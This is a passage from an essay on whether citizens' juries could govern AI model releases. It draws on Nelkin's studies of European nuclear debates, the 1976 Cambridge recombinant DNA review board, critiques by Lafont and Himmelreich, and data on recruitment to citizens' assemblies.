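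Nelkin thought Sweden's experiment, also begun in 1974, was somewhat more open. Swedish political parties and popular associations already ran study circles, small groups that met to learn about a subject. The government paid for energy discussions through this network, and about 8,000 circles took part. The associations could approach the nuclear question in terms of their own interests. The funding rules also explicitly let them hire their own specialists, which Nelkin thought was what participants most needed and which neither of the other two exercises provided.

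None of these was a citizens' jury, because nobody drew the participants by lot, and the study circles and discussion groups did not hear opposing witnesses and deliver a joint verdict. Rowe and Frewer, in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, separate public communication, consultation and participation by how information flows between the sponsor and the people involved. The German dialogue was mostly communication, from the sponsor to the public. A jury is participation, because information flows both ways and jurors can question what they hear.

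Applying Nelkin's argument to juries is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe where a jury resembles her cases, for example because its sponsor pays for the process and supplies the reading material, but weaker where juries differ from those cases, especially in how they recruit members and examine witnesses.

### What the sponsors thought was wrong

Nelkin also asked, with Pollak, why governments chose one procedure over another. *Citizen Participation in Technology Assessment* (Redelfs and Stanke, 1987) summarises their answer as three models, each based on a different diagnosis of public opposition. Officials who think people are badly informed give them more information. Officials who think people have lost confidence in the evidence turn to an advisory body, such as a science court, to establish the scientific truth. Officials who think people feel shut out hold hearings or set up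 citizens' committees.

None of these diagnoses allows for opponents who understand the plan and still reject it. A sponsor who starts from any of them will probably consider the exercise a success if opposition fades. *Evolution of the nuclear debate* (1978), which Nelkin wrote with Susan Fallows, describes American agencies "groping" for ways to reduce conflict, win acceptance for energy programmes and renew faith in government. The supporters of the Citizens' Track on AI want the public to have real influence, but a company could accept their warning about a backlash and conclude that it only needed to calm people down.

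The governments got little of what they wanted. In *Problems and Procedures in the Regulation of Technological Risk* (1980), Nelkin and Pollak reviewed hearings, inquiries, advisory councils, study groups and information forums in the United States and Western Europe, and found that these had "rather limited success" in reducing conflict or producing consensus. In the title of another version of the paper, they asked whether public participation was "Reality or Grand Illusion". So their evidence that sponsors tried to use participation for their own ends is stronger than their evidence that the sponsors succeeded.

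### Austria and the Netherlands

Austria's government held public debates between scientists for and against nuclear power in 1976 and 1977, but they did not settle the matter. In November 1978 the country held a referendum on whether to start up its first nuclear power station, which was already complete. Voters said no by about one percentage point. Pro-nuclear groups tried to organise a second referendum in 1980, but the plant never opened. Pollak described Austria as the only country where politics had ended a nuclear programme, "at least temporarily". With the station finished, the decision had nearly been made, but the public still overturned it because the government had agreed to ask a yes-or-no question and act on the answer.

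The Dutch argued for years about what citizens should be asked to discuss about nuclear energy. Hagendijk and Terpstra (2004), in *Technology, risk and democracy*, trace the dispute to a government plan of the early 1970s to build three more reactors. The usual planning procedure let citizens comment on where the reactors should go. At the local meetings, activists insisted on discussing whether the country needed nuclear energy at all, which the procedure did not provide for.

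The synod of the Dutch Reformed Church, the main trade union federation and the association of municipalities then pressed for a national debate. Opposition politicians and campaigners drafted a plan with an "open start", in which the government's papers would count for no more than anyone else's. In 1979 the government adopted much of the plan but dropped the open start and made its own 1,200-page report the starting point. It also said it could set energy policy whatever the debate concluded. Prime Minister Dries van Agt told a newspaper in 1980 that he was already convinced nuclear energy was necessary, but that the Netherlands first needed a debate "to drum this into the people".

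The government's design fits Nelkin's argument, but the steering committee that ran the debate from 1981 did not follow it. The committee's nine members belonged to five political parties and disagreed about nuclear power, and its chairman openly supported nuclear power. The committee treated the government's report as one source among many and let the public raise any subject. After a fight in parliament, the debate also covered the future of the two existing power stations. According to Hagendijk and Terpstra, the committee knew that the fate of its final report would depend on whether people accepted the process as legitimate.

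The committee reported in 1984 that new reactors had little public support. The government still decided in 1985 to build more, and shelved the plan only after Chernobyl in 1986. The organisers had kept the question and the information out of the sponsor's control, but they had no power over how the sponsor responded.

### What changed nuclear policy

Nelkin compared the results across Europe in a 1981 article for Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future. Opponents who slowed or stopped nuclear programmes generally did so through courts, elections, referendums and mass protest.

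West German courts imposed a de facto moratorium on nuclear power until the government solved the waste problem. When the government proposed a waste site at Gorleben, more than 50,000 people demonstrated, and the state's prime minister said he could not go ahead against such opposition. In Sweden, the nuclear issue helped bring down the Social Democratic government in 1976. In a 1980 referendum, an option to build six more reactors narrowly won with 39% of the vote. Nelkin's article credits the Swedish parties with carrying the debate and does not mention the 8,000 study circles. That is a poor result for the circles, the best-designed exercise in her essay, although they may have influenced the parties that ran them.

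French protest was as intense as anywhere, but the courts, parties and local councils gave protesters no way to affect policy, and the nuclear programme continued on schedule. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, more than three-quarters of French people polled thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not be told the truth about it. Even so, 45% wanted the programme to continue and 37% opposed it. These figures suggest that a government can pursue a policy without controlling what people believe. The French government could continue despite public distrust of its information because few people expected to have any influence.

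The sponsor's financial stake also mattered. The governments of France, West Germany and Sweden, which had national nuclear industries, had become the most active promoters of nuclear energy. Austria and the Netherlands had no such industry to protect, and their governments were more responsive to the public. Nelkin thinks this explains only part of the difference, because the debates in France and West Germany went very differently even though both countries had large industries and few energy resources of their own. She gives more weight to the official channels open to critics.

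Both factors work against a jury sponsored by an AI developer. The developer has a larger stake in its own model than most governments had in reactors, and jurors who disagree with its decision have no obvious court or ballot to turn to. In the EU, the Commission's powers over models could give them a way to challenge the decision, if officials took a jury's findings seriously.

### Did Nelkin call it co-optation?

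In the French version of her 1979 essay, Nelkin warns that scientific expertise can serve as packaging for policies that politicians have already settled, and that governments undermine their own reforms by being ambivalent about them. For example, officials accepted that citizens needed experts, but feared that paying for them would bring lawsuits and delays. Some also found it paradoxical for one part of government to fund opposition to another part's projects. People often describe arguments like Nelkin's as warnings about co-optation, which means drawing critics or the public into a process so that they lend it legitimacy without gaining influence over the decision, though the French version does not use the word.

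Redelfs and Stanke, graduate students who were interns at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, write that participatory procedures "are easily co-opted" and that token participation could preserve the status quo. They cite a 1984 text by Nelkin and two works by other people for this, so the phrase is not necessarily hers.

Topçu (2022) goes further than the 1979 essay in *From Resistance to Co-Management*, examining how French institutions responded to anti-nuclear protest and how critics themselves change once they join expert circles. Critics may come to share the experts' view of which objections are reasonable, which is a subtler danger than a biased leaflet. This is more likely on a standing body than on a jury that meets for a few days.

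Levidow examined state-sponsored public assessments of agricultural biotechnology, which can include lay panels. In his view, these exercises assumed that the technology meant progress and turned deeper disagreements into questions about regulation. Some participants tried to discuss alternative futures for farming, but the organisers left little room for this. These assessments are closer to citizens' juries than anything in Nelkin's nuclear cases, and a sponsor could unintentionally introduce the bias Levidow describes. An AI developer might sincerely ask jurors which safeguards a model needs because no one at the company has considered that the answer could be not to build it.

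### Five failures to look for

The nuclear cases suggest five ways a sponsored panel can go wrong. The list is not Nelkin's, and the Dutch examples come from Hagendijk and Terpstra. The right-hand column applies each failure to an imagined jury on an AI release.

| Failure | In the nuclear cases | Warning sign in a jury on an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor has already decided | Van Agt wanted a debate to win people over to a conclusion he had already reached | The company has announced a launch date before the jury meets |
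| The question covers how, but not whether | Dutch officials asked where to put three reactors | Jurors can choose safeguards but cannot recommend holding the model back |
| The interested party supplies the information | The nuclear industry prepared material for the German dialogue | The developer writes the briefing and selects the test results |
| Participants have no experts of their own | The French council could not produce its own studies | Every technical witness works for the developer or depends on it for contracts |
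| The sponsor keeps important facts secret | The French government could withhold documents it considered confidential | The developer won't let jurors or their advisers see tests that the model failed |

Hiding a model's failed test from jurors is worse than giving them a narrow question. They can complain about the question in their report, as the Dutch activists did at their meetings, but they can't complain about a result they never learn of. Some secrecy is justified, because detailed results on biological weapons could help someone make a weapon. But a trusted expert who advises the jury should still see those results, so that the developer isn't the only judge of what they mean.

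The first failure is hard to identify. Companies plan launches months ahead, so a provisional date is weak evidence of it. Better evidence would be a written commitment, made before the jury meets, about what the company will do if the jurors say no.

### Arnstein's ladder and Walker's hired grassroots

Sherry Arnstein had made a blunter argument ten years before Nelkin's essay. Her article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) defines participation as a redistribution of power to people whom politics and the economy currently exclude. The ladder has eight rungs, which Redelfs and Stanke summarise in three groups:

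- Manipulation and therapy, in which the powerful "educate" or "cure" the participants. Arnstein does not count these as participation.
- Informing, consultation and placation, in which people can hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on their views. Arnstein calls these tokenism.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which citizens share decisions, hold most of the authority over a programme, or run it themselves.

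The French council was tokenism by this standard, and so is any jury whose sponsor may ignore it, however fair the lottery and the witnesses. Only juries with stronger mandates, such as a veto over releases, would reach the top group. The standard seems too harsh on advisory juries, because published advice can embarrass a company or give a regulator grounds to act. But it is useful for answering organisers who cite a well-run discussion as proof that the public has a say.

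Another weakness of the ladder is that two of its categories, manipulation and therapy, depend on the motives of the powerful. Redelfs and Stanke leave both out of their own classification because they wanted procedures that a researcher could observe. Outsiders can check who wrote a jury's briefing, but they can seldom prove that a company meant to manipulate the jury.

The ladder's other weakness is that it measures only power. Laird (1993), in *Participatory Analysis, Democracy, and Technological Decision Making*, criticises earlier work that treated democracy as a single quantity to trade off against technical competence. He argues that forms of participation differ in several ways, and particularly emphasises what participants learn. A jury with a binding vote would rank high on Arnstein's ladder even if the developer's brochure were its only reading material, but it would do badly by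 Laird's standard.

The University of California, Los Angeles sociologist Edward Walker studied consultants whom businesses and other clients pay to mobilise the public on their behalf, for example by getting people to write to their representatives. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), he found that these consultants often target people who are already likely to respond. The letters may be sincere, but politicians hear from a group that the consultants selected for its usefulness.

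Walker writes about lobbying campaigns, so this also applies to juries only by analogy. The nearest equivalent would be an AI company that recruited a "public panel" from its keenest users. Even if every member could speak freely, the company would have a good idea of the result before they met.

### What a jury's design can prevent

Defenders of juries can reply that their method already deals with much of this. Dienel and Crosby devised it before any of Nelkin's European cases, with protections that the nuclear exercises lacked. A lottery is a good answer to the problem Walker describes, because a sponsor that doesn't run the draw cannot fill the panel with supporters. It also protects the panel from activists, who find it much easier to pack a public meeting than a random sample. Hagendijk and Terpstra note that the Dutch organisers had to worry about capture by opponents of nuclear energy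 as well as about a lukewarm government.

But the five failures in the table do not include biased recruitment, so other parts of the design have to deal with them. An oversight panel that included the developer's critics could reject a question about how to release a model and insist on asking whether to release it. It could also strike misleading passages from the briefing. Opposing witnesses give jurors some of the independent expertise that the French council lacked. Giving the jury money to hire its own specialist, as Sweden's rule suggests, would be a simple improvement.

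These protections are weaker for AI than they would be for an incinerator. An independent engineer can assess an incinerator from its published design and similar plants elsewhere, but an independent expert can say little about an unreleased model without access to it, which the developer controls. A critic who has never tested the model will sound vague beside an employee who has spent weeks on it, even if the critic is right. The jury's specialist would therefore need the same access as the company's testers, and the company would have to agree to this before anyone knew what the tests would show.

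An oversight panel can't stop a company from making up its mind in advance either. The best argument that sponsors will behave well anyway is that they want legitimacy, and a rigged jury won't provide it. The Dutch committee reasoned roughly this way when it opened up the national debate, but newspapers, parliament and a large protest movement were all watching it for signs of bias. Even then, activists never stopped suspecting that the debate was a trick, and Hagendijk and Terpstra think the suspicion eventually became self-fulfilling.

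A jury on an unreleased model might meet for three days under confidentiality agreements, with little public attention. Its members would also depend on their briefing far more than the West German public depended on the nuclear industry's material, which people could compare with years of press coverage and the arguments of a well-organised opposition. The jurors might never have heard of the model before they opened the information pack.

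## The case against lay panels deciding releases

Some political theorists doubt that a few people picked by lottery have any right to bind everyone else, so they would not let a jury decide a release even if its sponsor were honest, the question fair and the briefing complete. Other critics worry that lay people may not understand the evidence, that a jury takes months, and that some test results are dangerous to share.

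### Deferring to strangers

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, makes the best-known argument about authority in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. She objects to mini-publics whose decisions bind people, but not to panels that inform public debate. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) restates the argument in reply to her critics.

Lafont starts from the premise that people who make political decisions impose them on others with an equal right to make them. A correct decision is therefore not enough, because the people who must obey it are owed reasons they could come to accept. Citizens can still delegate decisions. A voter who picks a candidate for the party's programme has some reason to expect the candidate to decide as she would herself with enough time and information. Lafont calls deference "blind" when someone has no such reason, as when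 a voter chooses by tossing a coin.

A randomly selected panel mirrors the public, including its disagreements. Suppose a jury votes 14 to 6 to allow a model's release. Lafont thinks people outside the jury have no more reason to believe that the 14 share their values than that the 6 do. If they have to accept the verdict anyway, they are obeying strangers who, as far as they knew, could have decided either way.

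On this view, the jurors' superior knowledge doesn't help. A person who knows nothing about virology can knowingly defer to someone who shares her goals and knows more. But she can have excellent reasons to think a jury will get the right answer and still have no idea whether that answer will fit her values.

Lafont's claim about the 14 and the 6 seems too strong. If the jury is a fair sample, roughly 70% of the public would side with the majority after the same hearings. Someone with no idea which side she would take therefore has about a 70% chance of agreeing with the verdict. The political theorist Robert Goodin made a related argument to Lafont, citing a proof that under certain conditions majority rule gives people their way most often. Lafont accepts that deferring to a majority for that reason is not blind, which leaves more room for binding juries than she concludes. But this reply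 doesn't help people who know they belong to a lasting minority. A patient with a rare disease who hopes a new model will help find a treatment can predict that most jurors will care less about that treatment than she does.

Another reply, which Lafont attributes to Jane Mansbridge, is that deference to a body isn't blind if citizens have authorised it and can revoke its power. Lafont answers that people could authorise a dictator on the same terms. The comparison is harsh for a jury that has a few days to answer one question, but she is right that consenting to a procedure doesn't give people influence over its outcome.

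Hélène Landemore, who wants citizens' assemblies to govern AI, thinks people chosen by lot can represent others. She reports that 65% of the members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate said they did not speak only for themselves. Jurors can also publish their reasons, and they have to live with the result. This gives outsiders some reason to trust them, but a jury with binding power only has to explain its decision afterwards, which is easier than having to persuade people before the decision takes effect.

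Another reply to Lafont is that AI companies now make release decisions themselves. By her test, nearly everyone defers blindly to a chief executive whom they did not choose and who profits from the release, so a binding jury looks better. But Lafont would have panels challenge prevailing views and supply the wider public with arguments, and leave decisions to institutions that any citizen can contest. Where no such institution exists, as in most of the United States, her argument supports creating a regulator at least as much as it supports refusing a jury.

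She sees a risk even in non-binding verdicts. In a hypothetical referendum, people with no opinion follow a panel's recommendation and raise support from 65% to 80%. Opponents would then face what looked like overwhelming public agreement, even though many supporters had never considered the question. An AI company could use a favourable jury verdict in the same way, by quoting the vote and leaving out the reasons.

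### Himmelreich's alternative

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, objects to the broader demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he argues that this demand is poorly justified because it meets no real need for legitimation, and that new forums would duplicate existing ones.

Many of a developer's decisions, such as a chatbot's tone, probably need no public mandate. A release that puts a thousand bystanders at risk is different, because they have not agreed to the danger and cannot avoid it by choosing another product. Whether a jury would duplicate a regulator's work depends on the country. The European Commission can already restrict a model, so a European jury would have a regulator to advise. An American jury would fill a gap in regulation that Congress has discussed but not closed.

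Himmelreich also points out that participation takes time and money, which can itself create injustices. Open meetings favour people with free evenings. A paid lottery is fairer. The French climate convention compensated its members and made up lost earnings where relevant, according to Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*. But the sponsor has to fund these payments with money that could have paid for more testing.

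Himmelreich's remaining objections are that participation can be morally short-sighted and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system needs a right of appeal more than a seat on a panel. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A regulator could still consult a jury under this view, but it is a good argument against a company convening one as a substitute for regulation.

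### Can lay people judge the evidence?

Ter-Minassian, an Oxford researcher who ends up favouring a mixture of experts and citizens, also sets out the case for leaving AI to experts. Drawing on *Le goût du vrai* by the French physicist and philosopher Étienne Klein, she presents the argument that scientists settle questions by evidence rather than by vote, that they give more weight to those who know more, and that outsiders often misread normal scientific disagreement. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' advice on lockdowns had to override public opinion. This example is less clear-cut than it seems, because epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a school closure would prevent, but their expertise could not determine how much lost schooling was acceptable to prevent them.

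The philosopher of science Heather Douglas thinks experts make such judgements inside their technical work too. Her examples in *Inserting the Public into Science* are deciding how to record a borderline result and whether to reject data that look unreliable. Each choice makes one kind of error more likely and another less likely, and most of the people who suffer from the errors are not scientists.

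Simple algebra can separate the jurors' part of a release decision from the experts'. Suppose evaluators think there is a probability *p* that a model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model is *r* times as bad as holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is right when *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If the two errors are equally bad, the evaluators should hold the model back only when they think it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. No test can measure *r*, but jurors could choose it without being able to estimate *p*, provided somebody had explained what each error would mean.

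Douglas would bring lay panels in early. Panels that meet after the experts have finished may deliberate well but have little influence on the analysis. A jury on an AI model would be more useful if it met before evaluators designed their tests and told them which errors to avoid.

### The Cambridge board

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge a technical dispute of this kind in 1976. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a new organism might escape and cause disease. In 1974 many biologists voluntarily postponed the experiments that worried them most, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for continuing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, issued guidelines in June 1976 that ranked laboratories from P1 to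 P4, the most secure.

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, which several of its own biologists thought unsafe. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the university's newspaper notice of a public meeting mentioned renovating space for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA. A local newspaper's cover story then reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. After two crowded hearings, the city council halted the research for three months and asked for a review board.

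City manager James Sullivan chose the members himself, without a lottery. His letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), explains why he rejected two other designs. He thought that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals, the partisans would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He decided against a board of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists and few of them were undecided.

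Sullivan chose nine residents for the panel, and Cramer lists their occupations in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They included a public health nurse, a nun on the staff of a hospital's board, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, two former councillors and Sheldon Krimsky, an environmental policy specialist at Tufts University. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The chairman, who was also the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women to vote.

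They had to say whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. They could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports and, with Sullivan's approval, hire their own consultants. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses included NIH officials, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had criticised the guidelines.

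The board unanimously recommended in December 1976 that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The council voted 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977 to turn almost all its recommendations into law. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) imposed these conditions among others:

- P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
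- Laboratories had to train their staff, check the purity of their strains and test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect experimental bacteria in their workers' bodies and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee needed at least one member from the community, and a new city committee would review every proposal.
- Experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous were banned. Breaking the rules could cost $200 a day and lead the city to close the laboratory.

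Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reports that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, thought it had educated itself very successfully. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought that requiring the weakened strain made P3 work safe enough for P4 experiments. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board by the end, said that this requirement came from a University of Michigan study and that the other extra rules also came from groups that had already examined the research. A jury needs to be able to choose sensibly among experts' proposals, which is a more modest skill than devising safeguards.

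Krimsky's own account, published alongside Park and Thacher's article *Dealing With Experts* (1977), suggests that members did more than choose whom to trust. They noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and evolutionary theory, with little hard data, and that results from ideal conditions might not hold in a working laboratory. They also worried about illnesses that take years to appear, so they asked for a national register of laboratory workers. Krimsky was praising a body he had sat on, but these criticisms are reasonable, and the gap between ideal and working conditions matters just as much when a company tests an AI model.

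The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive wrote internally that the battle "has been fought" in Cambridge while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. Another company, Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in neighbouring Somerville after residents objected. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strict ordinance anchored the industry in Cambridge. Cambridge Day counts 130 companies with permits in the city today. Nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research.

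### How far Cambridge supports a jury on AI

The board is good evidence that people who have never worked in a field can reach a sensible verdict on a dispute in it, but it is weaker evidence for citizens' juries. Sullivan picked people with a record in public life, two of them doctors, and they spent about 100 hours on the question. A three-day jury has perhaps 24 hours, and a lottery might not select anyone with medical training.

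The safe outcome is also weak evidence of their judgement, since a board that had simply approved the NIH guidelines might look just as wise today. Wald and Meselson didn't measure what the members had learned. Surveys before and after deliberation offer firmer evidence that lay people can follow an argument, though on a less technical subject. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, researchers surveyed a random sample of voters, briefed them and surveyed them again. Many had opposed letting parliament choose the president because they didn't want a politicians' republic. They changed their minds after concluding that only the political parties could afford a national campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician.

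Park and Thacher, who sympathised with the critics of the research, credit much of the board's independence to dissenting scientists in Cambridge. Board members could hear one Nobel laureate contradict another about published guidelines. Jurors judging an unreleased model would find few such witnesses outside the company that built it.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told the Crimson that almost all the debate concerned accidents and that people ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Experts had framed the problem around containment, and the board's charge did the same. A jury on AI could make the opposite mistake if its briefing covered malicious users but not what the model might do by itself.

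### Months of deliberation, weeks to launch

Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took four and a half. The council extended its moratorium to cover the delay, so the research stopped for about seven months. MIT had P3 laboratories waiting, while Harvard lost little because its own would not be ready until May or June.

AI developers work to much shorter schedules than citizens' juries. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned launch was at most about a month away. A jury called then would have had no more time than that, and organisers usually need longer just to recruit jurors. If the developer had to wait seven months, its rivals might launch several models in the meantime, and the jury would be studying an outdated one. Ter-Minassian lists this mismatch among the arguments for expert control.

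A standing jury would remove most of the delay. An organiser could recruit 60 people for six months, teach them the basics of AI testing, and call 20 of them for three days whenever a model crossed a threshold. Without the threshold, four developers that each released six models a year would need 24 hearings a year.

Cambridge had trouble keeping its permanent committee going. In 1979 the chair reported that so many members had left that no properly constituted committee remained to enforce the rules. According to Scheffler, an enquiry from Biogen in 1980 revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. The company wanted predictable rules, so it helped the city write new ones.

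The ordinance is also a useful model for setting thresholds in advance, a task with no launch deadline. The board considered classes of experiment, and officials then checked individual proposals against the rules. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city committee had to approve the change, so the NIH could not weaken Cambridge's protections on its own. An AI jury could similarly ask that developers get outside approval before relaxing a threshold.

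Rules made in advance go out of date, however. The 1977 ordinance dealt with university research, which typically used less than 10 litres of bacterial culture. Biogen needed at least ten times as much, which raised new questions about waste, and in 1981 the council added a separate procedure for large-scale work. AI thresholds would probably need revising more often than every four years.

### Test results that jurors cannot repeat

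The Cambridge board held both open and closed sessions. The NIH guidelines were public, and a laboratory's floor plan was unlikely to help anyone cause an epidemic. But disclosing AI test results on biological weapons or unpatched software flaws could do real damage. Other results would mainly help competitors by showing how the developer trained the model.

Jurors could swear to keep confidential material secret and face legal penalties for breaking that oath, as American grand jurors do, but even reliable people make mistakes, and the risk grows with the number of jurors. If each of 20 jurors has a 1% chance of accidentally leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Security vetting might reduce that risk, but it would also exclude people with foreign relatives or criminal records, so the jury would no longer be representative of the public.

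A redacted briefing is usually better. Jurors can judge a biological risk without seeing instructions for causing harm, as long as they know how much the model helped a novice, how sure the evaluators are and what the safeguards prevented. Whoever redacts the briefing could also remove findings that embarrass the company, so the jury's own expert should check it against the full results. Commercial secrets are easier to handle because many lose their value at launch, when the jury can publish its full report.

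Secrecy makes Lafont's objection harder to answer. Outsiders might accept a verdict they dislike if they can read the reasons for it, but a jury that relies on secret evidence can only ask them to trust it. A secret hearing is a poor basis for a binding verdict, though it might be acceptable for advice to a regulator that has seen the same evidence and must answer for its own decision.

### A local jury and a worldwide product

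In 1976 Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone was talking only about Cambridge. People came to Harvard from everywhere, he said, and "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". He meant this as reassurance. Vellucci replied, in effect, that the neighbours would be exposed first. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived, and the dean admitted he would sympathise.

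Vellucci's answer works for a laboratory but not for an AI model, which has no neighbours in this sense. Even if a jury in Massachusetts kept a model off the local market, someone in another country could still use it to attack a Boston hospital. Political theorists disagree about who should have a say in such cases. Under the "all subjected" principle, the people who must obey a decision should have a say, and under the "all affected" principle, everyone whose interests it affects should. Lafont applies the first principle even to democracy beyond the state. For a release decision, the people who must obey are mainly the developer and its prospective users, while those affected include anyone an attack could reach.

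Adding more local juries could make things worse. Suppose juries in five countries each have a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous model, and approval in any one country is enough for the model to spread. The chance that all five refuse is only 17%. Requiring unanimous approval would solve that problem but let any one country deny a safe and useful model to the rest.

Developers can also move to avoid local restrictions. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, feared delays in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and took some of his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. The Californian company Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville because it expected neighbouring Berkeley to regulate such work. An AI developer could launch elsewhere just as easily, though few would want to lose a market the size of the European Union.

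A global assembly would better represent everyone the technology affects, but it would take the longest to organise, and governments would argue over who ran the lottery to choose its members. A local jury can still help by saying what risks its own community will accept, as long as nobody presents its answer as the view of the whole world.

### Which mandates survive

Setting thresholds in advance is the best of the four mandates proposed for juries. Jurors would mostly decide which dangers are acceptable, with no launch date to meet and little need for secret results. An elected body could debate their recommendation before adopting it, as the Cambridge council did, and this would answer most of Lafont's objection. A national threshold would still not protect people from models released in other countries, so governments would have to coordinate.

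Juries are also still a good option for reviewing a release afterwards, because speed and secrecy are smaller problems by then. Their findings would not be binding, but would give the public and regulators something specific to argue about.

A citizens' jury can practically advise on a single release only if it is a standing jury and an independent expert has checked its redacted briefing. Preferably, a regulator would receive the advice. Without these arrangements, jurors would learn about the release mainly from the developer.

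Nearly every objection applies to a binding veto, since a small group would be deciding for the whole world, partly on evidence it could not publish. A power to delay would be easier to defend. The jury could hold a model back for, say, 60 days while an accountable public body made the final decision, much as the research in Cambridge waited for the council's vote. In the United States, Congress would first have to create that body.

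## Whether a jury represents the public

Jurors are volunteers, and a jury of 20 is a small sample of the public even if nobody refuses to serve. This weakens one reply to Cristina Lafont's objection to binding juries, because the reply depends on the jurors being a fair sample, so that a 14 to 6 vote suggests about 70% of people would agree.

Organisers who call a jury representative may mean that everyone had an equal chance of serving, that its members resemble the public in traits such as age, sex and education, or that they resemble the public in opinion, for example in how many of them trust AI companies. A jury can have any one of these qualities without the others. A pure lottery with compulsory service would give everyone an equal chance, but could still pick 15 men for a jury of 20. A jury with the right number of women, pensioners and graduates might consist entirely of people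 who are enthusiastic about chatbots.

### From letters to seats

Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to advise six parliamentary committees on reaching net zero emissions, documented its recruitment unusually well. Parliament sent 30,000 letters. According to Climate Assembly UK, 80% went to addresses picked at random from the whole country and 20% to addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. The organisers received 1,748 acceptances, or 5.8% of the letters. Each letter invited everyone aged 16 or over at the address, so the share of invited people who accepted was lower. A computer then picked 110 members to match the population on seven criteria, with no more than one from any household, and 108 attended.

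Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who surveyed 282 panels for the OECD in 2020, found that 59% recruited members by a two-stage lottery. The first stage might involve sending 2,000 invitations in a small town or 30,000 across a whole country.

Spada and Peixoto (2025) calculated acceptance rates from a later version of the OECD's database in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*. The median was 4% across the 343 panels that reported a rate. Nine in ten had rates below 11%, and only four had rates above 40%.

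Some volunteers also drop out after the organisers have selected them. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, gives both figures for three well-known panels:

| Panel | Accepted the invitation | Turned up after selection |
|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium | 3% | 70% |
| Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, British Columbia | 7% | 63% |
| Civic Forum, Netherlands | 8% | 52% |

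Shorter panels seem to have higher acceptance rates. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, cites average rates of about 20% for British citizens' juries and 30% for eleven local juries in Spain. He warns that organisers calculate these rates in very different ways. For example, the organisers of a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the lottery. The acceptance rate was therefore 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted. Even when the rates are calculated generously, most people decline to take part in most panels.

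### Why people decline

If refusals were random, the people who accepted would still be typical. To find out why people refuse, Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of three Belgian panels. The panels were the G1000, a one-day national event; the G100, a weekend in a small municipality; and the Climate Citizens Parliament, which met for three weekends in the province of Luxembourg. In each case, about 3% of those contacted accepted. None of the panels paid its members, though all three covered expenses and arranged childcare. The G100's volunteers recruited three members by ringing 115 random phone numbers; the other 44 came through friends, family and advertisements.

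Three reasons for not attending came up in more than ten interviews each. Some people wanted to keep their free time for their family or business. Others already had a wedding, a class or a shift that day, and a few of them were sorry to miss the panel. Still others thought the panel would have no effect on politics.

The less common reasons were feeling unqualified, disliking groups, and believing all politics is rigged. A construction worker said he would gladly give his opinion on a new roundabout but not on social security. A retired man had once said "something stupid" at a local meeting and didn't want to go through that again. A 64-year-old man thought politicians consulted people only to look as if they were listening.

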